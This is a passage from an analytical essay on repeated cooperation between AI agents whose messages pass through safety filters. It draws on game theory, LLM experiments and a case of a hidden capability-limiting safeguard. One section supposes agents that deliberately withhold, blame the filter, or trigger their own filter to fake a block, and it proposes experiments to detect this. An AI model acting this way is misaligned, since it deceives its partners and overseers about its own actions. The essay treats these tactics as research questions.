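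The most direct test on language models is already dated. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran these as fixed programs for 1,000 rounds at a time. The payoffs were the same as the firms'. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. In the noisy version, every action had a 10 percent chance of changing into its opposite.

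Without noise, pairs of cooperative strategies written with the basic prompt averaged 3.00 for ChatGPT-4o and 2.99 for Claude. With noise, the averages fell to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o and 2.07 for Claude. Under the same noise, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 in the long run, and two generous ones with g at one third about 2.74. ChatGPT-4o's strategies scored fairly close to the generous pair, while Claude's scored below the tit-for-tat pair.

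The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When Willis and colleagues first presented Claude with the dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, its cooperative strategies averaged 2.51 under noise. They suggest that the realistic setting helped the model allow for accidental defections.

They also simulated competition in populations of twelve agents, where successful types replaced unsuccessful ones until only one type was left. Noise usually helped the aggressive type. In populations that started with equal numbers of each type, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 4 percent of runs without noise and 15 percent with it under the basic prompt. When the model had criticised and revised its own strategies, the figures were 16 and 37 percent. Noise didn't help in at least one case, where ChatGPT-4o's basic aggressive strategies started with eight of the twelve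 places and won 66 percent of runs without noise and 59 percent with it. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so small differences may be chance. The researchers argue that noise disguises aggression because a partner can't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

More recent models add noise of their own. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) recorded 200,000 decisions by five commercial models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with no external errors. For every player in every game, they counted the rounds in which the player departed from the nearest of four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Dividing this count by ten gives an implied error rate per round.

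| Model | Implied execution noise per round |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 21.2% |

These figures do not measure how often a model chose one action and carried out another. Han and colleagues warn that departures can come from sensitivity to the prompt or from reasoning about the approaching end of the game, since the models knew which round was last. A model that consistently followed a strategy other than the four tested would also seem noisy. Ten rounds are too few to identify a strategy reliably, and matching play to the nearest of several strategies makes it look more regular than it is. A player that tossed a coin every round would differ from the nearer of always cooperating and always defecting in about 3.8 rounds out of ten on average, so a rate of 21 percent is more than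 halfway to random play.

Even so, if a model departs from its apparent strategy in 7 percent of rounds or more, a counterparty may find it very hard to notice a filter that blocks 0.4 percent of the model's messages. Such departures could also prevent the permanent breakdown that a one-way filter causes. Suppose that two tit-for-tat agents choose the wrong action 7 percent of the time, in either direction, and a filter then blocks 5 percent of their cooperative actions. An agent that meant to retaliate sometimes cooperates by accident, which can restart cooperation after it has broken down. Each agent averages about 1.96 per round in the long run, compared with 1 without these errors.

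Over time, noise may change which strategies people deploy. Han and colleagues calculated what happens in a population of 100 players that imitate successful neighbours and can use only the four simple strategies. At the original payoffs, the population spent 28 percent of its time in the long run on the always-defect strategy without errors, 61 percent with a 5 percent error rate, and 80 percent with a 10 percent error rate. Retaliation comes a round late, and errors let a permanent defector profit from that delay repeatedly. The calculation leaves out the generous and contrite strategies, which are designed to solve this problem, and its errors can turn defection into cooperation as well as cooperation into defection.

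### How current models respond to a defection

Whether agents built on current models would recover from a false block depends largely on how readily they forgive. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Tit-for-tat best described the model's play in every treatment. The model began by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, but once its partner had defected, it punished for longer than people did. Anwar and Georgalos connect this with an earlier finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection.

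These games had no noise, so every defection was deliberate and the model had less reason to overlook it. If it played the same way behind a filter, it would be using the strategy that copes worst with one-way errors. People became more lenient in the noisy laboratory games, but a model may not do the same when it learns about the filter.

An agent that knows it has failed to cooperate can try to make up for it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity to produce, and both profited if both held back. The researchers made one agent's opponent overproduce in round 6, and the agent raised its own quantity in response, from the cooperative level of 3.75 to 5. In the next round they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. The opponent's cut resembles contrition, in which the offender gives up more than its share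 for one round. This single demonstration doesn't show how often agents would respond to contrition by cooperating again.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on a larger scale in *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of a model how the last round had gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed both copies those decisions, and then asked each for its next move. In the most relevant cases, one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised without reducing its own payoff.

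| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

A contrite player would cooperate every time after its own offence, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always did. The victims' responses varied much more. Three of the four models forgave more often than the one third that the generosity formula allows, but a victim that has received an apology has more information than a generous tit-for-tat player, which sees only the defection. For Claude, the only model with a useful comparison, victims cooperated 46 percent of the time when the offender did not apologise. The offenders chose whether to apologise, so the apology may not have caused the difference.

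In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on part of its victim's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini did this after defecting alone, but not when Claude or Mistral did.

None of these agents had made a mistake. Ufeoshi and colleagues invented the previous round and told the offender that it had chosen to defect, and the game ended after one more move. A blocked agent, however, would know that it had tried to cooperate. Its partner might suspect this too, which could make forgiveness easier, or harder if the partner doubted the excuse.

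## Defection passed off as a filter error

If both firms overlook missing schedules because filters sometimes block them, either firm can deliberately withhold a few more and blame the filter. The calculations below use the same monthly exchange of schedules as before, with filters that independently block 5 percent of what each firm sends.

When both firms always try to send, each earns about 2.95 a month. Suppose the buyer deliberately withholds its schedule in one month out of 19. The filter still blocks 5 percent of what it sends in the other months, so 10 percent of its schedules never reach the wholesaler. If the wholesaler keeps sending anyway, the buyer earns about 0.10 more a month and the wholesaler about 0.15 less.

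The buyer profits only because the wholesaler accepts the excuse. A generous partner that retaliates after two-thirds of failures, whatever the explanation, removes nearly all of the gain. A partner that wants to forgive every real filter error has to distinguish those errors from deliberate defections.

### How long detection takes

One way to do this is to count failures using a sequential test, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which updates a score after every round and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The wholesaler can use it to tell whether the buyer fails 5 percent of the time, as an honest firm would, or 10 percent.

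The score starts at zero. A missing schedule is twice as likely if the buyer is cheating, so each one adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A schedule is slightly more likely to arrive if the buyer is honest, so each arrival subtracts ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054. If the wholesaler accepts a 5 percent chance of either wrong verdict, it concludes that the buyer is cheating when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and honest when it falls to −2.94.

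Against a cheating buyer, the score rises by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 a round. It ends at 2.94 in 95 percent of cases and at −2.94 in the rest, so its average final value is 2.65. The test therefore takes an average of 2.65 / 0.0207, or about 128 rounds, compared with about 159 for an honest buyer. For firms that trade monthly, 128 rounds is more than ten years, but agents that exchange a message every minute would finish in a little over two hours.

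The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates. It assumes that the wholesaler tests for exactly the rate the buyer causes and keeps sending until it reaches a verdict.

| Failure rate of the cheating buyer | Average rounds to a verdict if the buyer cheats | Average rounds if the buyer is honest | Buyer's total gain before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2,670 | 2,830 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 460 | 520 | 22 |
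| 10% | 128 | 159 | 12.5 |
| 15% | 38 | 52 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 19 | 28 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 8 | 13 | 4.0 |

Wald's formula somewhat understates these times, especially in the lower rows, because a single failure usually pushes the score past the limit rather than exactly to it.

A patient agent gains most by cheating very little. Halving its extra failures from 5 to 2.5 per hundred makes detection take almost four times as long, so its total gain nearly doubles. An agent that expects only 100 more rounds doesn't have time to benefit from this, since a 6 percent failure rate would add only 2 to its payoff over those rounds.

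Counting also leads to wrong verdicts against honest firms. If the wholesaler starts a new test each time it clears the buyer, it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly condemning an honest buyer in each test, and will do so after about 3,200 rounds on average.

The larger danger is that the wholesaler has the wrong error rate for the filter. If an honest buyer's schedules fail 7.2 percent of the time, a wholesaler testing 5 percent against 10 percent is as likely to condemn the buyer as to clear it. A buyer could easily reach that rate in spring, when more of its messages mention fertiliser. A cheat can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that its messages are unusually hard to classify.

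Withholding is much easier to detect when the filter is more accurate. If the filter blocks only 0.4 percent of schedules and the buyer withholds often enough that 5 percent go missing, the formula gives about 33 rounds.

### Cheating only on large orders

In the table, every round is worth the same, which favors the wholesaler. Suppose instead that one order in 19 has payoffs twenty times as large as the rest, and that the buyer withholds only on those. The wholesaler still finds 10 percent of schedules missing, so if it only counts failures, it needs the same 128 or so rounds to detect the cheating. In that time the buyer cheats on about seven large orders and gains about 250, compared with 12.5 for a buyer that cheats equally often on ordinary orders.

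The wholesaler can respond by keeping a separate record for large orders. An honest buyer would fail on two in a row only one time in 400, so two failures would make most partners suspicious. But by then a defecting buyer has gained about 74. The figure of one in 400 also assumes that large orders are no more likely to trigger the filter than small ones, which may be false if a large order for ammonium nitrate looks more dangerous.

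No record helps much when a single order is worth more than the rest of the relationship. The buyer can behave perfectly until then, withhold once, and blame the filter. Suppose the wholesaler thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of this. After the schedule fails to arrive, the probability that the buyer withheld it is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69 percent.

That is too low to be sure the buyer is guilty and too high to ignore. With a filter that blocks 0.4 percent of schedules, the figure rises to 97 percent. Improving the filter therefore makes the excuse less believable, even from an honest firm whose message really was blocked.

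### Price wars without a cheat

Well before AI agents existed, economists were studying partners who can't tell cheating from bad luck. One solution is to punish every bad result, even when everybody believes nobody cheated.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price also depends on random changes in demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

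Let m be a firm's profit in a normal period, c its profit under competition, w the chance that a normal period triggers a price war, and δ the weight the firm gives to the next period relative to this one. If cooperation resumes T periods after the trigger, the firm's expected discounted profit is

c/(1 − δ) + (m − c)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)w).

A firm that secretly produces more raises m, but it also lowers the price, which raises w. In equilibrium the two effects balance, and no firm gains by cheating.

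Every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price came from weak demand. They fight the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. In one of Green and Porter's examples, a price war has a 2.5 percent chance of being triggered each week and lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. Green and Porter add that these values are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

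The two trading firms could do the same. Whenever a schedule fails to arrive, both would withhold for a fixed number of months and then start sending again. One month is too short, because a firm that withheld in every normal month would earn 4.8 in that month and 1 in the punishment month after it, for an average of 2.90, while honest firms would average 2.77. With two months of punishment, the cheat's average falls to 2.27 and the honest firms' to 2.63.

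Excuses no longer matter under this rule, but honest firms spend 16 percent of their months withholding from each other and earn 2.63 instead of the 2.95 they would get if they could trust each other. Unlike the cartel firms in Green and Porter's model, which can't single out a suspect, the wholesaler knows whose schedule is missing and can retaliate against that firm alone. Honest firms average 2.90 with contrite tit-for-tat, which retaliates this way, as long as each learns when its own output is blocked.

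### Reviewing a partner's record in blocks

A firm can also overlook individual failures and judge its partner on a longer record. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) analyses an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) and sees only whether each period's work succeeds. Effort makes success more likely but does not guarantee it, so a failure may be due to low effort or bad luck.

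Under what Radner calls a review strategy, the employer pays a steady wage for R periods regardless of results, then counts the successes. If an honest worker succeeds with probability a in each period, the expected number of successes is Ra. The worker passes with at least Ra − B successes, where B is a margin for bad luck. A new review period then begins, but if the worker failed, both sides first spend M periods looking after only their short-term interests.

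Longer reviews work better because luck averages out. The typical variation in the number of successes grows only with the square root of R. Radner lets the margin B grow faster than that but more slowly than R, so honest workers almost never fail a long enough review, and B becomes small relative to R. He proves that if both sides care enough about the future, such strategies form an equilibrium that comes as close as desired to the best outcome.

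For the schedules, a review of 100 rounds might allow nine failures, when an honest firm expects five. An honest firm exceeds nine in about 2.8 percent of reviews. The penalty has to be long because a firm that withholds in every round earns 4.8 a round until the review ends. If both firms review each other and a failed review leads to 120 rounds of mutual withholding, a constant cheat averages 2.73 a round and honest firms average 2.83. Honest firms therefore lose less than under the two-month rule, but their losses are rare and large, since a firm that has done nothing wrong can face 120 rounds without cooperation.

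A buyer can also use the margin to cheat. If it counts its failures, it can wait until near the end of the 100 rounds, when the margin will still allow about four more on average, and then withhold on purpose that many times. The buyer gains about 7.4 from this, and the wholesaler loses about 11.6. The buyer gains much more if one of the last rounds happens to be a large order.

If the wholesaler reviews 1,000 rounds at a time and allows 63 failures, honest firms still fail the review only about 3 percent of the time, and the spare allowance shrinks from 4 percent of rounds to 1.3 percent. But the wholesaler then has to tolerate up to 1,000 rounds of cheating before it responds, and the penalty has to be about ten times as long.

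Radner notes the same weakness in his own model. A worker who has met the quota, or is too far behind to reach it, has no reason to make any effort for the rest of the review. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the worker and making the penalty longer for a larger shortfall, though he doesn't know whether these changes would produce the best possible equilibrium. For the two firms, a penalty that grows with the shortfall would at least give an unlucky buyer a reason to keep sending.

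The reviewer could also keep the running count secret, so that the worker can't tell when it is safe to stop trying. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, study how much a principal gains by observing results privately and committing to a way of using them, compared with an equilibrium based on public results. Under their conditions, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate in both cases as the players become more patient, so secrecy can help but doesn't change the order of magnitude of the loss for very patient players. Secrecy would also be hard to arrange here if the buyer learns of its own blocks and can keep the same count.

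All of this depends heavily on the errors being independent. Radner warns that his analysis would not hold in general if the worker learned at the start of a random event that continued to affect payoffs. A filter that always blocks one phrase in the buyer's standard schedule creates this kind of lasting problem. An honest buyer that doesn't work out which phrase is blocked could fail all 100 rounds.

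### People with chance as an excuse

The best evidence on whether anyone would exploit such cover comes from studies of people. Most of them use the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another, who has no say.

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave the dictator only two options. In their "plausible deniability" treatment, if the dictator took too long, a computer picked one of the two with equal probability, so a recipient who got the worse outcome couldn't be sure the dictator had chosen it. Dana and colleagues found that dictators were significantly less generous in the treatments that obscured the link between choices and outcomes, in this way or others.

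Because the computer could pick either option, no outcome in that game clearly showed what the dictator had chosen. In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) separated chance from the dictator's choice by controlling which outcomes chance could produce. They paired up 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and each pair divided $20. With probability p, chance set the division, and otherwise the dictator did. Everyone in the room saw each pair's final division, but the recipient never learned whether chance had set it.

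When chance intervened, the recipient got either $0 or $20 in half the pairs, and either $1 or $19 in the other half. The two amounts were equally likely, because dictators in a pilot had tried to make up for a chance event that favoured them. Each dictator played with p at 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent, and chose only after learning that chance had not intervened. Similarly, an agent might know that its filter would have let a message through.

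The version with $1 gives the clearest result, because dictators rarely choose to give exactly $1 for its own sake.

| Dictator's choice when chance could give the recipient $1 or $19 | p = 0 | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 69% | 34% |
| Gave $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Gave nothing | 17% | 10% |

When chance could also have produced a gift of $1, nearly half the dictators gave exactly that amount. They could have kept the last dollar too, but giving nothing would have revealed that the choice was theirs. In the $0 version, 57 percent split equally and 30 percent gave nothing when p was 0. As p rose, more of them gave nothing, and none ever gave $1.

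An agent that wanted to blame a filter would also have to imitate the filter by sending nothing or a standard refusal, since a misleading schedule would reveal the defection.

Most of the effect appeared at the lower values of p. The number of dictators who switched to the disguised amount was statistically significant when p rose from 0 to 25 percent and from 25 to 50 percent, but not from 50 to 75 percent. Even at 25 percent, chance imposed the selfish division one time in eight, far more often than most filters block ordinary messages. The experiment therefore gives little guidance about a filter that errs once in 250 messages. It also had no later rounds in which the partner could retaliate. Andreoni and Bernheim attribute the results to people's wish to look fair, a motive that a purchasing agent may not have.

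People may also behave better towards someone who has treated them well. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2014), in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave the second player an excuse in two games where the first player had already acted. In the trust game, the first player can entrust money to the second, who decides whether to return some. In the moonlighting game, the first player can also take money from the second. The excuse had no effect on how often the second player reciprocated. Trading partners are more like these players than like a dictator and a stranger. The question isn't settled, though, because people have chosen more selfishly in some trust games when they had an excuse.

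### False excuses and mistaken explanations by AI agents

No published experiment appears to test whether an AI agent will deliberately fail to act and blame a filter. The strategies Willis and colleagues tested were fixed programs that gave no reasons for their moves. Some of the models Ufeoshi and colleagues tested apologised and then defected again, which breaks a promise but doesn't give a false account of what went wrong.

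Evidence that a model deceives people in some other setting wouldn't show whether it passes off defection as a filter error. To do this deliberately, an agent has to know that a filter exists, see that it would gain by withholding, and expect that its partner can't check. An agent that doesn't know about its filter might still withhold, but would need another excuse.

A false explanation can also be an honest mistake. Suppose the buyer's schedule doesn't arrive and the wholesaler asks why. The buyer's agent replies that a safety filter blocked it, but the filter's log shows no block. The agent may have withheld the schedule deliberately and made up the reason. Or a network fault may have stopped the message, and the agent, which could tell only that sending had failed, guessed the most familiar cause. Or the model may have declined to write the schedule, and a later session of the same agent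 found no schedule in its records and inferred a block.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and blame itself for something the filter did, though a deliberate cheat has no reason to do so. Anthropic's software labels a classifier's block a "refusal", so an agent that reads only that word in its records might conclude that the model itself had declined.

The wholesaler loses the same amount and sees the same message in every case, but how to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. Retaliation makes deliberate withholding less profitable, though it can't correct an agent that believes its own explanation. Clearer error reports would help that agent but wouldn't stop one that is cheating.

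An experiment could separate deliberate false excuses from mistakes by recording what the filter did to each message and comparing that with the agent's account. Researchers would vary how much the agent gains by withholding and whether its partner can see the record. Deliberate excuses should become more common when the agent gains more by withholding and less common when the partner can check. Mistakes should be about as frequent in all conditions, and some should leave the agent worse off. Andreoni and Bernheim used the same logic with people when they varied how often an outcome could be blamed on chance.

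Such a test would still miss an agent that triggers its own filter on purpose. If the buyer's agent has learned which words trigger its filter, it can put them in a schedule it would prefer not to send. The filter then does block the message, so the record supports the agent's excuse. Only a departure from the agent's usual wording would suggest that the failure was deliberate.

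## Silent blocks and disclosed refusals

A partner's willingness to believe that a filter caused a failure depends on who learned of the block, and how. There are four cases:

| Case | What the blocked agent knows | What the counterparty receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns of the block | Nothing | Silence |
| Only the blocked agent learns of it | That its message failed | Silence, unless the agent explains |
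| The counterparty gets a notice | Usually that its message failed | A notice it can't check |
| The counterparty gets a notice with proof | That its message failed, and why | A reason it can verify |

A block that leaves the counterparty with only silence is a silent block, and one that comes with a notice is a disclosed refusal.

### What silence suggests

If 10 percent of buyers never deliver and the filter blocks 5 percent of honest buyers' schedules, then among 1,000 new buyers, 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 honest firms will be silent. As with the single large order discussed earlier, one silence therefore raises the wholesaler's suspicion that a buyer is a cheat to 69 percent.

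One delivery proves that a buyer is not a cheat, because these cheats never deliver. A second silence raises the probability that the buyer is a cheat to 98 percent if blocks are independent, but leaves it at 69 percent if the filter blocks the same text every time. The probability also depends on the proportion of cheats. If only 1 percent of buyers never deliver, it is just 17 percent after one silence.

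If the buyer's agent learns of the block, it can reword the schedule and try again. With two independent attempts, the filter silences only about 2 of the 900 honest buyers instead of 45. Those two are worse off than before, though, because 98 percent of the buyers who stay silent are now cheats.

The agent can also tell the wholesaler what happened, but a cheat can give the same excuse. If every cheat does, the wholesaler's suspicion stays at 69 percent. If only half do, it falls to 53 percent for buyers that give the excuse and rises to 100 percent for those that say nothing.

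### What a notice suggests

A genuine notice from the filter shows that the buyer tried to send something, but it also gives the wholesaler reason to suspect that the output was prohibited. Suppose that 10 percent of outputs are prohibited, d is 60 percent and α is 5 percent. Of 1,000 outputs, the filter blocks 60 of the 100 prohibited ones and 45 of the 900 permitted ones. The notice therefore raises the wholesaler's estimate of the probability that the output was prohibited from 10 percent to 57 percent (60 out of 105).

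An honest firm may be better off if the block is silent. Suppose that for every 1,000 messages, another 200 negotiations end because the buyer loses interest. If these look the same as blocks, the wholesaler sees 305 silences, of which 60, or about 20 percent, come from blocked prohibited messages. Silence is less damaging here because buyers often go quiet for ordinary reasons. When a buyer has promised a schedule, silence looks like a broken promise, and the notice may be better.

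A more accurate filter makes each notice more damaging. With α at 0.4 percent, the filter blocks fewer than 4 of the 900 permitted outputs, so 94 percent of its notices concern prohibited ones. Each notice is less damaging when prohibited outputs are rare. With α back at 5 percent and only 1 percent of outputs prohibited, 11 percent of notices concern prohibited outputs.

Disclosing the reason for a block can help separate the honest firms from the others. Suppose the filter labels each block "weapons" or "misleading statement". Of the 45 false blocks, 40 are labeled "weapons" because the messages mention ammonium nitrate, while 50 of the 60 correct blocks are labeled "misleading statement". A weapons notice then means a prohibited output only 20 percent of the time, and a misleading-statement notice 91 percent of the time. These proportions are invented, and a real counterparty could only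 draw such conclusions if it knew the filter's error rate for each label.

### Why silence can protect a seller with bad news

Suppose the wholesaler has a laboratory certificate for each batch of fertiliser. The certificate shows what the batch is worth to the buyer, which is equally likely to be any value between $300 and $500 a tonne. The wholesaler can't forge a certificate, but it can withhold one.

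If certificates always arrive, a seller gains nothing by withholding one. A buyer that receives no certificate offers the average value of the batches whose certificates are withheld. The seller with the best of those batches would do better to show its certificate, which lowers the average for the rest. This repeats until only the seller of a $300 batch has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling.

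Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops if some people have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. In his model, company managers may or may not have received news about their firm's value. Investors can't distinguish a manager with bad news from one with no news, so a manager with bad enough news keeps quiet.

A filter that sometimes blocks certificates has the same effect. Let t be the point in the price range below which sellers hide their certificates, with 0 standing for $300 and 1 for $500. Silence then comes from two groups. A share t of sellers hide certificates, for batches with an average value of t/2. The filter blocks a further share α(1 − t), whose batches have an average value of (1 + t)/2. A seller exactly at t must do equally well by hiding and by disclosing, so the buyer's estimate after silence must equal t:

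[t · t/2 + α(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [t + α(1 − t)] = t.

This simplifies to α(1 − t)² = t², so

t = √α / (1 + √α).

When α is 5 percent, t is about 0.18, and sellers hide the certificate of any batch worth less than about $337. Sellers choose 82 percent of the silences, and the filter causes the rest. When the filter blocks a seller's certificate, the batch is worth $418 on average, but the seller gets an offer of $337.

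Because of the square root, hiding declines much more slowly than the error rate. Reducing α from 5 to 0.4 percent makes false blocks 12.5 times rarer, but the share of sellers that hide falls only from 18 to 6 percent.

If a seller could prove that the filter had blocked its certificate, buyers would again assume the worst about unexplained silence, and every seller would send its certificate. The proof stops working if sellers can trigger their own filters at will. A seller with a poor batch could then cause a genuine block, so a buyer that saw proof of a block would again offer only $337.

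### When a confirmation might be lost

Silent blocks can also prevent two honest agents from acting together. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who would both gain from a joint action, but only in circumstances that one of them can't observe. Their computers automatically exchange messages and confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost.

In the two-firm delivery scheme, for example, a firm should join only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its partner will. Suppose the scheme is available in half of all months, and only the buyer knows which. In those months, the buyer's software sends a message to the wholesaler's software saying that the scheme is available. The wholesaler's software sends back a confirmation, the buyer's software confirms receiving it, and so on. A filter has a 5 percent chance of silently blocking each message.

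A wholesaler that receives nothing should use its own lorries, since the scheme is probably unavailable. If a buyer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the filter stopped its message, with probability 0.05, or the message arrived and the filter stopped the confirmation, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. In 51 percent of these cases, the wholesaler has received nothing and will stay out. The buyer therefore can't be 75 percent sure that the wholesaler will join, so the buyer stays out too.

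The same reasoning applies to a wholesaler that received the message but no reply to its confirmation. The chance that the confirmation never arrived is 51 percent, and in that case the buyer stays out, so the wholesaler should too. The argument repeats for any number of confirmations. Neither firm joins even after a hundred messages, when each knows that the scheme is available and that the other knows it too.

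The firms can avoid this by agreeing to stop after one message. The buyer then joins after sending the message, because it has a 95 percent chance of arriving, and the wholesaler joins if it arrives. Adding a confirmation would reduce the chance that both join from 95 to 90 percent.

Another solution is to tell the sender about blocks. If the buyer's software reliably reports whether each message got past the filter, and both firms know this, one delivered message is enough. If the filter blocks the message, the buyer knows and stays out. The wholesaler needs no notice, as long as messages can't be lost in any other way.

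### Visible and announced intentions

Firms that can verify each other's blocks can ignore them and punish only deliberate withholding. In the monthly exchange of schedules, with α at 5 percent and blocks verified, a threat to stop cooperating permanently deters cheating if the chance of another round is at least (1 + 0.95)/4, or about 0.49. Without verification, that chance must be at least 0.54, and the first false block ends the cooperation.

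Verification raises honest firms' average only slightly, from 2.90 a month under contrite tit-for-tat to 2.95, but it has a larger benefit in that firms that cheat can no longer use their excuse.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how seeing a partner's intentions affects people's play. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma from their earlier experiment at Harvard, with the same 1/8 error rate, but let 84 of the players see both the move their partner had chosen and the move that had taken effect.

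The benefit of cooperating was either 1.5 or 4 times its cost. Cooperation is an equilibrium at both ratios if players can see each other's intentions, but not at the lower ratio if intentions are hidden. At that ratio, two players who cooperate until one of them intends to defect average 0.875 points a round, while a player who always defects against such a partner averages about 0.41.

Cooperation was significantly higher at both ratios when intentions were visible, and about as high as in games without errors. More than two thirds of the players used strategies that ignored outcomes. Players who could see intentions also used simpler strategies than those who couldn't, mostly remembering no more than the previous round. Rand and colleagues suggest that players in the earlier experiment remembered more rounds because they were trying to work out what their partners had intended.

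Some players still cared about outcomes. At the low ratio, about 15 percent treated an accidental defection as a deliberate one, so even proof of a false block might not protect an honest firm from every partner. At the high ratio, about 19 percent retaliated only when their partner had both intended to defect and done so.

These results are the best evidence for the case with proof, because the software's reports were always true and everyone knew it. Some comparison groups came from earlier sessions, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The experiment also didn't address whether a partner's choice was prohibited, so seeing a partner's intention to cooperate didn't incriminate the partner.

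Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players send a message indicating their intended action without proof, so they could lie. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally.

The messages increased cooperation in the high-return version of the game and reduced it in the low-return version. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points with high returns and 1 point with low returns. In both versions, a player who cooperated alone lost 2 points. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such messages promote cooperation only if the players already have a self-interested reason to cooperate. An agent's unsupported claim that its filter blocked a schedule may likewise help established partners more than firms with little to lose by cheating.

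Disclosure can also make people trust a program more but consider it less fair. Chua and colleagues had people play StarCraft II against a program whose actions passed through a filter, and told some of them how strong the program was. The informed group gave it an average of 2.62 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 3.90 in the other group, and 4.31 for trust, compared with 3.50. There were only 23 responses, and the researchers disclosed the program's strength, not its blocks, so the effect of announcing a block remains untested.

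### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that was silent by design. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the model's system card described a safeguard for requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips. The safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user or sending the request to another model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

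The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are patterns added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of the model's parameters.

Some press reports described this as a silent switch to a weaker model. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the program would "default to a less capable model", but that describes the later, visible version. The difference affects detection because a record of which model answered would reveal a silent switch but not a safeguard that alters the same model.

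The safeguard changed how the model produced an answer instead of blocking a finished one, so it was also not an output filter in the usual sense. A counterparty could find this harder to notice than a block. If an agent's message fails to arrive, its partner knows that something is missing, but a degraded answer looks like an ordinary poor answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The rate for those organisations could be much higher. If together they sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30 percent of their requests.

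Suppose that 5 percent of Fable 5's ordinary answers are poor and that every answer under the safeguard is poor. If the safeguard affects requests at the average rate, a poor answer has a 0.6 percent chance of being due to it. At an organisation where it affects 30 percent of requests, the chance is 90 percent. Most users therefore had little reason to suspect the safeguard when an answer was poor, but AI researchers had good reason to.

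Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction to concern about helping other developers build powerful systems that pose similar risks but may lack similar safeguards. The company defended the secrecy in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It argued that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Hiding the safeguard, it said, allowed a narrower target and an earlier release with very few false positives.

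Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic didn't openly downgrade these requests, as it did in other areas. Understanding AI reports another worry, that the restrictions would stop academics from benchmarking the model. A benchmark score means little if the developer may have weakened some answers without disclosing it.

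Other critics opposed the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI as arguing that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Making the safeguard visible doesn't answer that objection. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considered the restriction legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

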